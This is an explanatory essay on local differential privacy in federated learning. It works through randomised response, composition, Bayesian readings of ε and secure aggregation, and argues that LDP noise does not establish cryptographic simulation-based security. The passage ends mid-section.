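# Local differential privacy as a security guarantee in federated learning, and what simulation proofs of it establish

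## Federated learning, local noise and proofs by simulation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. The clients keep their raw data and send a central server either the results of computations on it or a deliberately distorted copy. These results can still reveal a good deal about the data, so in many systems each client adds random noise before sending anything. Local differential privacy (LDP), the usual measure of the protection this noise gives, bounds how much a noisy message can reveal about the input behind it.

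Cryptographers instead show that a protocol protects its users by proving that an adversary could have generated everything it sees using only the outputs the designers intend it to have. Some papers on federated learning argue that such a proof works because the clients' noise satisfies LDP. Whether that follows depends on what each definition compares.

### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) traces the term "federated learning" to a 2016 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues, and divides a typical training round into five steps. The server selects some of the available clients, such as phones that are charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. Those clients download the current model, and each computes an update from its own data. The server then combines the updates and uses the result to change the shared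 model. On phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training a model typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The update is often a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error on that client's data. Without further protection, the server can inspect every gradient it receives. Attackers have reconstructed training images from such gradients, so the scheme in *Measuring Lower Bounds of Local Differential Privacy via Adversary Instantiations* (2022) has each client randomise its gradient before an untrusted server sees it.

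A client can add noise to its data or to the gradients it computes during training, and the choice has large consequences for privacy. In the first case, the client sends a noisy copy of its data once and takes no further part. The protocol in *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017), which finds the most common values in a population, uses a single response of this kind from each user. In the second case, the client adds fresh noise to each new gradient. In the *LDP-Fed* (2020) system, participants compute gradients on their private data, perturb them and upload them over repeated rounds, with only some participants uploading in any given round.

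### What ε-LDP bounds

A client runs a randomiser, an algorithm R that takes the client's input x, makes some random choices and outputs the message to send. R satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for every pair of possible inputs x and x′ and every set S of possible messages,

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0 the message has the same distribution whatever the input, so it carries no information about the input. A larger ε allows the distributions for different inputs to differ more. The probabilities in the formula come only from the random choices inside R, so the bound holds however common an input is, and whatever side information or computing power the adversary has.

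Suppose a client holds a number between 0 and 10 and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and density exp(−|y|/λ)/(2λ) at y. The parameter λ sets the spread, and here it equals 10/ε. If the server receives a 12, the density of that message is proportional to exp(−2/λ) for a client whose number is 10, and to exp(−12/λ) for a client whose number is 0. The ratio is exp(10/λ), which equals e^ε. The server learns less from a message of 7, for which the ratio between the same two inputs is exp(4/λ), or e^(0.4ε). The ratio is at most e^ε for any message, because no two inputs differ by more than 10.

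The idea of local noise goes back to the statistician Stanley Warner, who in 1965 proposed that survey respondents randomise their answers to sensitive questions. Later work builds on the definition of an ε-local randomiser in *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008).

A looser version, (ε, δ)-LDP, adds a small allowance for failure:

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

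In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a review of more than 70 papers, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) note that the vast majority of work on LDP sets δ to zero. Their formula for the (ε, δ) version compares the probabilities of single messages instead of sets of messages, which is harmless when δ is zero but weakens the guarantee otherwise. For example, a randomiser could send the raw input with a random serial number drawn from 1/δ possibilities. Each message would have probability at most δ, so the single-message inequality would hold for every ε, yet the server could read the input. The version with sets excludes this randomiser, because the set of all messages that contain x has probability 1 when the input is x and 0 when it isn't.

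Ordinary differential privacy is often called central differential privacy to distinguish it from the local kind. Clients send their raw data to a trusted server, which adds noise to whatever it publishes. The same inequality then compares the published results on two datasets that differ in one person's contribution. Clients have no protection against the server itself.

Local noise removes the need for that trust but reduces accuracy. Suppose 10,000 clients each hold a 0 or a 1, the server wants the total, and ε is 1. A trusted server can add one Laplace draw with λ = 1 to the exact total, for a typical error of about 1.4. If every client adds its own draw, the typical error of the total is about 141. Better noise can't close this gap, because Beimel, Nissim and Omri proved in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011, first version 2008) that any local protocol in which each of n clients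 sends one message must have an error on the order of √n/ε. Deployments of LDP therefore involve very large numbers of reports, up to a billion for a spam classifier at Snap, according to Avent and colleagues.

### What each release costs

Under the composition rule, the ε's of several releases about the same input add up. A client that answers one question about its record at ε = 0.5 and another at ε = 1 has a guarantee of ε = 1.5 for the pair. The client draws its noise independently each time, so the two probability ratios, at most e^0.5 and e^1, multiply to at most e^1.5. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues build the rule into their definition of a local algorithm, which may query one person's data any number of times as long as the separate ε's sum to no more than the overall ε, or privacy budget.

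Under the post-processing rule, any computation on the noisy message leaves the privacy guarantee intact if it doesn't use the raw input again. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) states this as a proposition for both randomised and deterministic computations. If a client sends its age with noise at ε = 1, and the server rounds the result to the nearest decade, ε is still 1.

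These rules explain why the total ε differs between noisy data and noisy gradients. If a client sends a noisy copy of its data at ε = 1, the server can train on that copy for 500 rounds, or train ten different models on it, without increasing ε, because all of that is post-processing. (If the client later sends a second copy with new noise, composition applies and the total is 2.) With noisy gradients, the client computes something new from its raw data in every round, so each round adds a term to the sum. The server may also choose what to request next based on earlier answers, since the model it broadcasts in round 2 depends on the gradients from round 1, and the sum rule still holds in that case.

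A client that sends a gradient at ε = 1 in each of 500 rounds ends with a guarantee of ε = 500. This upper bound allows probability ratios of about 10^217, which makes it practically meaningless as a guarantee. The true leakage could be much smaller, and analysts who accept a non-zero δ can use composition rules under which the total ε grows more slowly. But to keep the sum of the ε values at 1, a designer must give each gradient ε = 0.002, which requires Laplace noise 500 times as wide.

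A client's total privacy loss depends on how often it takes part. Avent and colleagues expect a phone in a large deployment to take part in a given training task only once, in which case it reveals information through a single gradient and the number of rounds hardly matters. A hospital that trains with a handful of other hospitals will usually take part in every round, so its privacy loss accumulates over all of them.

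### Which inputs the bound covers

So far "the input" has meant whatever the client feeds into its randomiser. That's clear enough for a phone user with one number to report, but not for a hospital with 1,000 patient records, and two systems with the same ε can protect very different things.

The pairs of inputs that a guarantee makes hard to tell apart are its neighbouring inputs. At record level, neighbours are datasets that differ in one record, so the guarantee hides whether a particular patient is in the data. At client level, the guarantee covers the replacement of the client's whole dataset by any other. Avent and colleagues read LDP in federated learning in the client-level way: the randomiser takes a user's entire local dataset, and the bound must hold with respect to any possible other dataset. (For central differential privacy they define the client-level version a little differently,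 by adding or removing all of one client's records.)

A record-level guarantee implies a client-level guarantee, but a much weaker one. Changing all of the hospital's 1,000 records takes 1,000 steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step can contribute a factor of e^ε. A record-level ε of 0.1 therefore gives a client-level ε of 100.

Fu and colleagues complain that many authors loosely call a federated system "local" whenever it has no trusted central server. But a hospital that already holds its patients' records in the clear can act as their trusted party, and the noise it adds to its update may satisfy only the ordinary, record-level definition. In that case, the patients get central differential privacy with the hospital as curator. A reader who sees "ε-LDP" in such a paper needs to check what x and x′ range over before comparing its ε with another paper's.

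### Proofs by simulation

Differential privacy compares what a protocol does on two different inputs, whereas the cryptographic definition of security compares the real protocol with an imaginary one that is secure by construction. Lindell's tutorial on the method, *How To Simulate It* (2017), starts from the difficulty of making "the adversary learns nothing" precise. The adversary may already know a lot, so the definition requires only that it could have learned as much without taking part in the protocol.

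The definition depends on the kind of adversary. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from everything it has seen. A malicious adversary may depart from the protocol in any way. Semi-honest security is a weak standard, and Lindell warns that a party may be able to break a protocol that meets it just by choosing its random numbers non-randomly. It does rule out accidental leakage between parties who essentially trust each other, and designers often prove it first as a step toward stronger security.

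To prove a protocol secure against a semi-honest adversary, the designer first defines an ideal functionality, an imagined trusted party that takes everyone's inputs, computes an agreed function f and gives each party only its permitted output. The adversary's view of the real protocol consists of the corrupted parties' inputs, their random choices and all the messages they receive. The designer then constructs a simulator, an efficient algorithm that must produce a fake view from only the corrupted parties' inputs and permitted outputs. If no efficient test can tell fake views from real ones, the real messages gave the adversary nothing it couldn't have generated from those inputs and outputs alone.

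Write x for the list of all inputs, x_i and f_i(x) for the corrupted party's input and output, and n for the security parameter, which governs things like key length. For a deterministic f, the privacy requirement is that for every efficient test D there is a negligible function μ such that, for all inputs x and every n,

| Pr[D(Sim(n, x_i, f_i(x))) = 1] − Pr[D(view_i(x, n)) = 1] | ≤ μ(n).

The left-hand side is D's distinguishing advantage, which is how much more often D answers "yes" on one kind of view than on the other. The function μ is negligible if, for every polynomial p, μ(n) eventually falls below 1/p(n). For example, 2^(−n) is negligible, but 1/n^10 and any positive constant, however small, are not. When the inequality holds, the two views are computationally indistinguishable. Correctness is a separate requirement that the protocol deliver the right outputs.

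When f is itself random, as it is whenever noise is part of the intended output, the security definition compares the view together with all the parties' outputs, because matching the view alone isn't enough. Lindell's example is a functionality that gives each of two parties its own independent random sample of their pooled data. A faulty protocol might give both parties the same sample. A simulator can still reproduce each view on its own, since each contains one random sample. But each party knows exactly what the other received, which it shouldn't learn.

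### Adding three numbers

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of the clients' messages but no individual message. It is a good example for showing how a simulator works. If clients A, B and C hold 4, 9 and 2, the ideal functionality takes the three numbers and gives the server their sum, 15.

The clients can do without the trusted party by masking their numbers. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 115 counts as 15. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, which one adds to its number and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 15.

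| Client | Computes | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 37 + 81 | 22 |
| B | 9 − 37 + 15 | 87 |
| C | 2 − 81 − 15 | 6 |

The server adds 22, 87 and 6. The masks cancel, and it gets 15.

The server's view is the triple (22, 87, 6). The simulator, which is given only the sum, 15, picks two numbers at random, say 58 and 30, and sets the third to 27 so that the triple adds up to 15. In the real protocol, too, every triple that adds up to 15 is equally likely, so the real and simulated views have the same distribution and every test has an advantage of exactly zero. In practice, clients generate their masks from short shared keys, and the advantage is negligible instead of zero. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), each client instead splits its update into random-looking shares, and a committee adds them up.

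If C pools what it knows with the server, their joint view contains C's number and masks, from which they can work out that A and B hold 13 between them, but nothing else. If B joins as well, they can subtract B's 9 and C's 2 from the sum of 15 and learn that A holds 4. The protocol is still secure by the definition, because the trusted party's answer would have exposed A in the same way. The proof establishes that the messages leak nothing beyond the sum, but not that the sum is safe to release.

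### How to compute, and what

Beimel and colleagues distinguished secure computation from differential privacy in their 2008 paper. Secure computation addresses how to compute a given function without leaking anything except the result. Differential privacy addresses what to compute, since a function that exposes an individual will do so however securely the parties evaluate it. They describe a natural way to get both, which is to choose a differentially private function first and then build a secure protocol for it. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of definitions that combine the two fields, Meisingseth and Rechberger call the goals "essentially orthogonal". They also cover computational differential privacy, which relaxes the bound so that it need hold only against efficient adversaries.

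Both definitions can be written in terms of views. *Locally Private k-Means Clustering* (Stemmer, 2019) states LDP for an adversary who controls every party except one client. The adversary's view when that client holds one input must be close, in the e^ε sense, to its view when the client holds another. This definition involves no simulator or ideal functionality.

Secure aggregation and LDP impose very different requirements in the three-client example. If A's number changes from 4 to 5, secure aggregation gives the server 16 instead of 15, so the server can tell the two cases apart with certainty. This is consistent with the simulation proof. An ε-LDP protocol, however, must keep the probabilities of everything the server sees within a factor of e^ε. The inputs (4, 9, 2) and (5, 5, 5) both add up to 15, so secure aggregation must make them indistinguishable, up to a negligible advantage.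 LDP requires much less here. Because all three clients' inputs have changed, the probabilities of what the server sees may differ by a factor of up to e^(3ε).

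## One noisy bit sent to a server

Suppose a client holds one private bit x, which is 1 if its owner has a certain illness and 0 if not. The client sends the server a single bit y, which equals x with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and 1 − x with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, about 73% of reports are true. This is randomised response, Warner's survey technique, with the flip probability set by ε.

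To prove that this mechanism satisfies ε-LDP, we only have to check four sets of messages. The empty set has probability 0 and the set {0, 1} has probability 1, whatever the client's bit is. The message 1 has probability p if x = 1 and q if x = 0, and p/q = e^ε. The message 0 has probability q if x = 1 and p if x = 0. So no set of messages is more than e^ε times as likely under one bit as under the other. Because the ratio reaches e^ε, the mechanism doesn't satisfy the definition for any smaller ε.

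A designer can also start from the flip probability τ and compute ε = ln((1 − τ)/τ), the form that *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (2026) uses. For example, if a survey respondent tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and uses a second toss to choose the answer on tails, the answer is false one time in four. Then τ is 1/4 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

### Odds and tests

The factor e^ε is a likelihood ratio: a report of 1 is e^ε times as probable from an ill client as from a healthy one. Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about what the server believes:

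Pr[x=1 | y] / Pr[x=0 | y] = (Pr[x=1] / Pr[x=0]) · (Pr[y | x=1] / Pr[y | x=0]).

The left side is the server's odds after the report, and the first factor on the right is its odds before. The second factor is e^ε for a report of 1 and e^(−ε) for a report of 0. For any other ε-LDP randomiser, it stays between those limits. If the server's prior probability that such a client is ill is 1%, its odds are 1 to 99. At ε = 1, a report of 1 raises them to 2.72 to 99, or a probability of 2.7%. A report of 0 lowers the probability to about 0.4%.

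ε also limits how well any test can tell the two bits apart. Let a test answer "yes" with probability a when the client's bit is 1 and b when it is 0, so that its distinguishing advantage is A = a − b. Applying the LDP inequality to the messages that lead to "yes" gives a ≤ e^ε·b. Applying it to the messages that lead to "no" gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε·(1 − a). Adding the two gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε·(1 − A), and therefore

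A ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, prove the bound this way for attacks on trained models, and show that a non-zero δ adds 2δ to the numerator. The noisy bit reaches the bound exactly, since the test that repeats the report has advantage p − q. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the ε-LDP randomiser that keeps two populations as far apart as possible for the analyst. By this measure, a two-message randomiser with the same probabilities as the noisy bit is the best at every ε.

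| ε | True reports | Likelihood ratio | Largest advantage | A 1% prior after a report of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 | 0.46 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 55 | 0.96 | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 | 0.999 | 97% |

None of these advantages is negligible in the cryptographic sense, because ε does not depend on key length. That will matter when a simulator has to imitate the report.

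In the row for ε = 4, the advantage is near 1 but the posterior is only 36%, because healthy clients far outnumber ill ones. If 100 of 10,000 clients are ill, about 98 of them report a 1, but so do about 178 of the 9,900 healthy clients, whose bits flipped. Guessing "healthy" after every report is therefore the most accurate strategy until ε passes ln 99, or about 4.6. The report is still useful to an insurer, since a 1 raises the client's estimated risk 36-fold, from 1% to 36%.

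A report can move some priors by more percentage points than it moves a 1% prior. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) puts the largest shift at a prior of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1 that prior is 38%, and a report of 1 raises it to 62%. At ε = 8 it is 1.8%, and the same report raises it to 98.2%.

The last column of the table also gives the probability that an attacker correctly guesses a client's value from its report. Suppose the client holds one of 100 equally likely values, and the randomiser sends the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 99) and each other value with probability 1/(e^ε + 99). *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2025) shows that the attacker's best strategy is to guess the reported value, so the attacker is right whenever the randomiser sends the true value. At ε = 1, this happens 2.7% of the time,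 compared with 1% for a blind guess. At ε = 8, the attacker is almost always right.

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, report that the literature recommends ε below 1 but practitioners use larger values. They propose that the organisation holding the data first decide how large an increase in the odds it would tolerate for adversaries with different prior beliefs, and then convert those limits into an ε. For the noisy bit, ε is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the organisation will let the odds grow. An organisation that accepts a doubling of the odds can set ε to ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that accepts a tenfold increase can set it to ln 10, or about 2.3.

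Limiting only the advantage is simpler but gives a poor definition of privacy. Suppose a randomiser sends the raw bit, marked as true, with probability 0.05 and otherwise sends a blank. Its advantage is 0.05, the same as for the noisy bit at ε = 0.1, yet one client in twenty reveals its bit with certainty, and the likelihood ratio for those messages is infinite. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, give the central-model version of this example: an algorithm picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's record unaltered. Changing any one record changes the output probabilities by at most 1/n, but the algorithm always exposes somebody. The e^ε limit on the likelihood ratio rules out both schemes because it applies to every message, however rare.

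### Recovering the average

The server can't trust any single report, but it knows how often clients flip their bits and can correct for that. If a share f of the clients hold a 1, the expected share of 1s among the reports is f·p + (1 − f)·q, which equals q + f·(p − q). The server takes the share r that it actually received and computes

estimate = (r − q)/(p − q).

Say 3,000 of 10,000 clients are ill and ε is 1. On average the server receives about 4,076 reports of 1, of which 2,193 come from ill clients and 1,883 from healthy ones. From that count it estimates f as (0.4076 − 0.2689)/0.4621, or 0.30. The estimate is correct on average for any f.

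Each report has variance pq, whichever bit the client holds, and dividing by p − q magnifies the noise. The standard error of the estimate is therefore √(pq/n)/(p − q), or

e^(ε/2) / ((e^ε − 1)·√n),

which matches the error formula in Arcolezi and Gambs for two possible values. With 10,000 clients it comes to 0.02 percentage points at ε = 8, 0.14 at ε = 4, 0.96 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 the server's count of ill clients is thus typically off by about 96. That is better than the 141 it would get from Laplace noise, but still far from the 1.4 that a trusted server could achieve.

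For small ε the standard error is close to 1/(ε√n), so halving ε doubles the error, and offsetting that takes four times as many clients. Kairouz and colleagues describe the loss as a drop in effective sample size, from n to the order of ε²n, when the task is to tell two populations apart. At ε = 0.1, 10,000 noisy reports are about as informative as roughly 100 clean ones.

The relative error is largest for rare conditions. If an illness affects 1% of clients, an error of 10 percentage points is ten times the true rate, and the estimate may well be negative. To measure the rate to within a tenth of a point at ε = 1, the server needs about 920,000 clients.

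Some of this error would exist even without privacy protection, because the clients are only a sample of a larger population. *Tight Lower Bounds for Locally Differentially Private Selection* (Ullman, 2018) compares the sample sizes needed to estimate an average of this kind to within α. With a trusted server, about 1/α² + 1/(αε) clients are enough, while a local protocol needs at least about 1/(α²ε²). Ignoring constant factors, for α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 that means 11,000 clients with a trusted server and 1,000,000 without one. Of the 11,000, ordinary sampling error accounts for 10,000 and privacy adds only 1,000.

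### A vector of noisy features

Clients usually have more than one bit to report. Suppose a client holds k yes-or-no features and randomizes each one independently with privacy parameter ε. By the composition rule, the report of the whole vector satisfies kε-local differential privacy.

With 20 features at ε = 1 each, the total is 20, and the bound allows a likelihood ratio of about 485 million. An actual test does less well than this suggests, but the server can still tell a client with twenty 1s from a client with twenty 0s by taking a majority vote over the noisy features. Its advantage is 0.97, compared with 0.46 for a single feature. Two clients that differ in only one feature are no easier to tell apart than if each had sent only that feature. If the features are unrelated, the server has about a 0.2% chance (0.73^20) of recovering the entire vector, since it has to get every feature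 right, though this is roughly 2,000 times better than blind guessing.

A designer who wants ε = 1 to cover the whole vector has a few options, all of which lose a lot of accuracy. One is to give each of d features ε/d, as in the feature-by-feature scheme that *Locally Private Hypothesis Testing* (2018) describes. With 20 features, each gets 0.05, so 51.2% of the reported features are true, and 10,000 clients give an error of 20 percentage points per feature. A better option is for each client to pick one feature at random and report only that one at ε = 1. Only about 500 clients then report on any given feature, but the error is about 5 points, including the variation from the random choice of features. The client could also treat the whole vector as a single choice among 2^20 possibilities and randomise that, but at ε = 1 only about three reports in a million would be true.

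Ullman proves that this is unavoidable for one common task, finding which of d features has the highest average, if every client sends a single message. The number of clients must grow in proportion to d·log d, whereas with a trusted server it grows only with log d. In the proof, the features share one privacy budget, and each gets the equivalent of ε/√d on average. A gradient has one entry per model parameter, so the same sum can grow very large within a single round.

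### What the client has to trust

The proof for the single bit assumes only that the client flips its bit with probability q, independently of everything else, so the bound holds whatever the server's prior beliefs. Even if the server already knows the client's age, medical history and every other client's bit, the report changes its odds on this client's bit by at most a factor of e^ε.

Nor did the proof limit the adversary's computing power. With unlimited time, an adversary could find the short keys behind the masks in secure aggregation by trying them all. But a server that receives a flipped bit has nothing to search for, because no key exists that would undo the flip. (This supposes that the flips are truly random. Software that stretches a short seed into many flips brings the limit on computing power back.)

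Ullman points out that a user's privacy holds even if the server and all the other users are malicious, because the definition constrains only the randomiser, not the program that combines the reports. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that someone who intercepts the report in transit gets no more than the server does.

The client still has to trust its own randomiser. If the server also supplies the app, a dishonest version could skip the noise or draw the flips from a seed the server knows, and the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

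The client must also keep count of how often it answers. A malicious server can ask the same question again, and if the client adds fresh noise each time, 20 answers about one bit are like 20 features that agree: the server's advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.97. The client can defend against this by storing its first noisy answer and resending it. Arcolezi and Gambs describe this as standard in deployed systems such as Microsoft's, where a device reuses its noisy output as long as the underlying value stays the same. The repeats then reveal nothing new about the value. But when the value changes, the output may change too, and anyone watching can infer that something happened, such as the owner starting a diet or going on holiday.

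### What other people's data reveal

Suppose Alice is a smoker and the bit records whether she has lung disease. An insurer that knows nothing about smoking puts her risk at 1%. It then collects noisy bits from very many people whose smoking habits it knows, and learns that 5% of smokers have the disease. Its estimate for Alice rises to 5%, above the 2.7% in the table for ε = 1, even if she never sent a report.

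Kasiviswanathan and Smith use a study of smoking and lung disease to show why no useful method can promise that an adversary's beliefs about a person won't change. An adversary who learns something about people in general from the data can also learn something about a particular person. Dwork (2011) gives a similar example of a smoker named Mary, whose insurance premiums rise because of the study's finding and would have risen even without her data. Mary also benefits from the finding, because she enrols in a programme to stop smoking.

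Privacy researchers can promise a limit on the difference one person's data makes. If Alice sends a report at ε = 1, a 1 raises the insurer's 5% estimate to 12.5%, and a 0 lowers it to 1.9%. In both cases, the insurer's odds stay within a factor of e of what they would have been without her report.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove a formal version of this. The adversary starts with any belief about the whole set of inputs, including how people's inputs are related. In the real game, the protocol runs on the true inputs. In a second, hypothetical game, it runs with one person's input replaced by a fixed default value. If the adversary sees the same messages in both games and updates by Bayes' rule, differential privacy ensures that the probabilities it assigns to any particular set of inputs differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε) between the games. The exponent is 2ε because Bayes' rule divides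 the probability of the messages under one set of inputs by an average over all of them, and the replacement can change each by a factor of up to e^ε.

The total variation distance between the two sets of conclusions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is therefore at most e^(2ε) − 1. The theorem as printed has e^ε − 1, but its proof begins with an algorithm that satisfies ε/2-differential privacy. *Relations Among Different Privacy Notions* (Zhao, 2019) states the version with 2ε. That bound exceeds 1, and so has no effect, once ε passes 0.35. The adding-up argument used above for tests gives a tighter bound, (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which is 0.76 at ε = 1.

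The hypothetical game replaces only Alice's input, so everything her relatives reveal about her is in both games. Suppose Alice lives with four relatives, and either everyone in the household is infected or nobody is. The insurer's prior is 1%. If the other four each send a 1 at ε = 1, the odds are multiplied by e^4, and the insurer puts the probability that Alice is infected at 36% before she has sent anything. Her own report of 1 raises it to 60%. The theorem holds, and all five clients have kept to ε = 1, but it protects Alice very little here.

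Interpretations of ε often exclude such cases by assumption. In their odds calculation, Pathiraja and Reiter assume that an adversary's beliefs about everyone else don't depend on the target's value, and they warn that this can fail in small datasets or when records depend on each other. Humphries and colleagues measured how much such dependence can matter for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They used a clustering algorithm to divide real datasets so that the training records resembled each other more than they resembled the rest. Standard attacks could then identify the training records perfectly, even with differentially private training. The bound on the attacker's advantage doesn't cover this situation, because it limits the effect of one record and the attacker was learning from many similar ones.

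Zhao analyses a stricter definition, Bayesian differential privacy, which lets the other inputs vary with the target's, as they would in reality. Under this definition, the five reports from Alice's household have a combined ε of 5. To lower that to 1, each member would have to report at ε = 0.2, and whoever sets the noise would need to know in advance which clients live together.

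## The same noisy report tested against three ideal worlds

Some designers use LDP to argue that a protocol is secure in the simulation sense. Every message a client sends satisfies ε-LDP, so its distribution is nearly the same whatever the client's data. A simulator can therefore run the client's randomiser on made-up data. These designers conclude that nobody can tell the result from the real messages, so the protocol is secure against semi-honest adversaries.

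Whether this works depends on what the trusted party in the ideal world gives the server, and on how close the simulated messages must be to the real ones. The single noisy bit from the previous section is enough to determine whether it works for three choices of ideal world. First, here is the argument from a published system.

### The argument in a fraud-detection system

*Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated system in which a payments company such as SWIFT or Visa trains a model to spot suspicious transactions with help from banks. The company holds the transactions. Each bank keeps a flag on every account, set to 1 if the bank considers the account suspicious. The banks don't want the company to see these flags.

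The banks therefore send their flags to a third party, the flag collector, which takes part in the training on their behalf. For each transaction, the collector receives a random ID and two bits. One is the flag, and the other records whether the bank and the company hold matching details for the customer. The banks randomise both bits with an ε-LDP mechanism before sending them.

The collector is supposed to get no output from the protocol, but the security theorem allows leakage of the number of entries from each bank and whatever the training algorithm, SecureBoost, exposes to the collector. A simulator given only this leakage must produce a view that is computationally indistinguishable from the collector's real view.

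For each entry, the simulator picks a random ID and two random bits, then applies the randomiser to the bits. The real IDs are also random, so the simulated ones don't give it away. For the bits, Abadi and colleagues note that the differentially private mechanism produces both the real and the simulated pairs, and conclude that "due to the security of DP" the pairs "are differentially private and indistinguishable".

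This step fails badly at the ε = 10 used in the federated experiments. With randomised response, a bank then sends a wrong bit about once in 22,000 times. If twenty accounts have a flag of 0, the collector receives twenty 0s with probability 99.9%. The simulator starts from random bits, so its reports are fair coin tosses, and it produces twenty 0s about once in a million attempts. A test that returns "yes" on twenty 0s therefore distinguishes real reports from simulated ones with an advantage of 0.999. A simulator that started from 0 more often would pass this test but fail on accounts with a flag of 1.

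The theorem's second condition on the randomiser is that it give "optimal flag privacy", which Abadi and colleagues define through a game. A bank chooses its flip probabilities, and an opponent who knows them tries to guess the flag from the report. The bank tries to maximise the opponent's expected error while respecting the ε bound and caps on the flip probabilities, which exist because flipped flags spoil the training data. Optimal means only that no permitted choice does better. With tight caps and ε = 10, the best permitted choice may be to flip the flag very rarely.

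The proof is wrong to claim that the noise makes the collector's view simulatable from the listed leakage, but this doesn't amount to an attack on the system. The collector sees random IDs instead of names, so it can't connect a flag with a customer unless it colludes with the company, and the threat model assumes that every party follows the protocol. The parts of the proof that deal with a curious company or a curious bank don't use the noise. Both rely on a separate proof for the protocol that matches customer records, and the part about the company also assumes that SecureBoost can be simulated.

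The vocabulary probably contributes to the mistake. Researchers in differential privacy often call two distributions "indistinguishable" when they satisfy the e^ε bound. *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021), for example, uses "(ε, δ) indistinguishable" in this sense throughout a proof. Cryptographers use the same word to mean that every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Two distributions can easily satisfy the e^ε bound and still be trivial to tell apart by the cryptographic definition.

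### A server that may learn nothing about the bit

In the first ideal world, the trusted party gives the server no information about any individual client. As before, the real client reports its bit x correctly with probability p and incorrectly with probability q. The simulator doesn't receive x, so it outputs 1 with a probability s that can't depend on x.

Take the simplest possible test, which answers "yes" if the report is 1. Its advantage is |p − s| if the client's bit is 1 and |q − s| if the bit is 0. These two errors add up to at least p − q, the gap between the two real reports, so one of them must be at least

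(p − q)/2 = (e^ε − 1) / (2(e^ε + 1)).

At ε = 1 the gap is 0.46 and the error is at least 0.23. The best choice of s is 1/2, which gives an error of 0.23 for both bits. The test takes almost no computing power, so limiting adversaries to efficient computation doesn't change the result.

At ε = 1, the noisy report is distributed as if the client privately chose to send its true bit with probability 0.46 and the result of a fair coin toss with probability 0.54. Half of the fair tosses match the true bit, so the report is true 73% of the time, as before. The simulator can reproduce the fair tosses perfectly, so the error comes from the cases where the client sends its true bit, which the simulator doesn't know.

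A cryptographic proof would need the error to be negligible, but here it stays constant as the security parameter grows. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys leaves the error at 0.23, because ε doesn't depend on key length. The argument mistakenly treats a small constant as a negligible function. Since ε is often 1 or more in practice, the constant may not even be small.

### A server that may learn only the total

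This ideal world is arguably too strict, because the server runs the protocol to learn something. Perhaps the trusted party should give the server the exact number of clients whose bit is 1, which the simulator could then use.

Suppose there are two clients, and compare the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). The total is 1 in both cases, so the simulator receives the same information and must produce the same distribution of fake reports. The real reports at ε = 1 have different distributions:

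| Reports received | If the bits are (0, 1) | If the bits are (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 53.4% | 7.2% |
| (1, 0) | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| (0, 0) | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| (1, 1) | 19.7% | 19.7% |

The test that outputs "yes" on (0, 1) separates the two cases with an advantage of 0.46. As before, the simulator must be off by at least 0.23 for one of them. Giving the simulator the total of the noisy reports instead of the true total wouldn't help, because the noisy total also has the same distribution in both cases.

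The simulator does much worse with more clients. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clients hold a 1, and a test with the true list of bits built in counts how many reports match it. The definition covers every efficient test, so it includes this one. About 731 of the real reports will match. The simulator is given the number of ones but not which clients hold them, so only about 500 of its fake reports will match, averaged over all possible lists. Chance typically shifts either count by no more than about 16. For at least some lists, then, the test can distinguish real reports from fake ones almost without error.

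Secure aggregation passes the simulation test that local noise fails, because a simulator that knows the total can reproduce the masked messages exactly. *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026) gives such a proof for a protocol that computes an exact total. The server sees only an aggregate signal and an aggregate noise term, and the simulator generates both from the total. The proof requires the noise to be independent of the clients' data and to cancel exactly in the aggregate. It does not use ε, and Gaussian or Laplace noise would work equally well because the noise distribution is irrelevant to the server's view.

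That freedom exists because the server never sees one client's message on its own. If it did, the distribution would matter a great deal. A client that adds Laplace noise with a spread of 10 to a salary of 50,000 has practically revealed the salary, even if the noise later cancels out of the sum.

### Why a smaller ε doesn't rescue the argument

A designer could shrink ε until the simulator's error is negligible, but the reports would then be useless, as a short proof shows.

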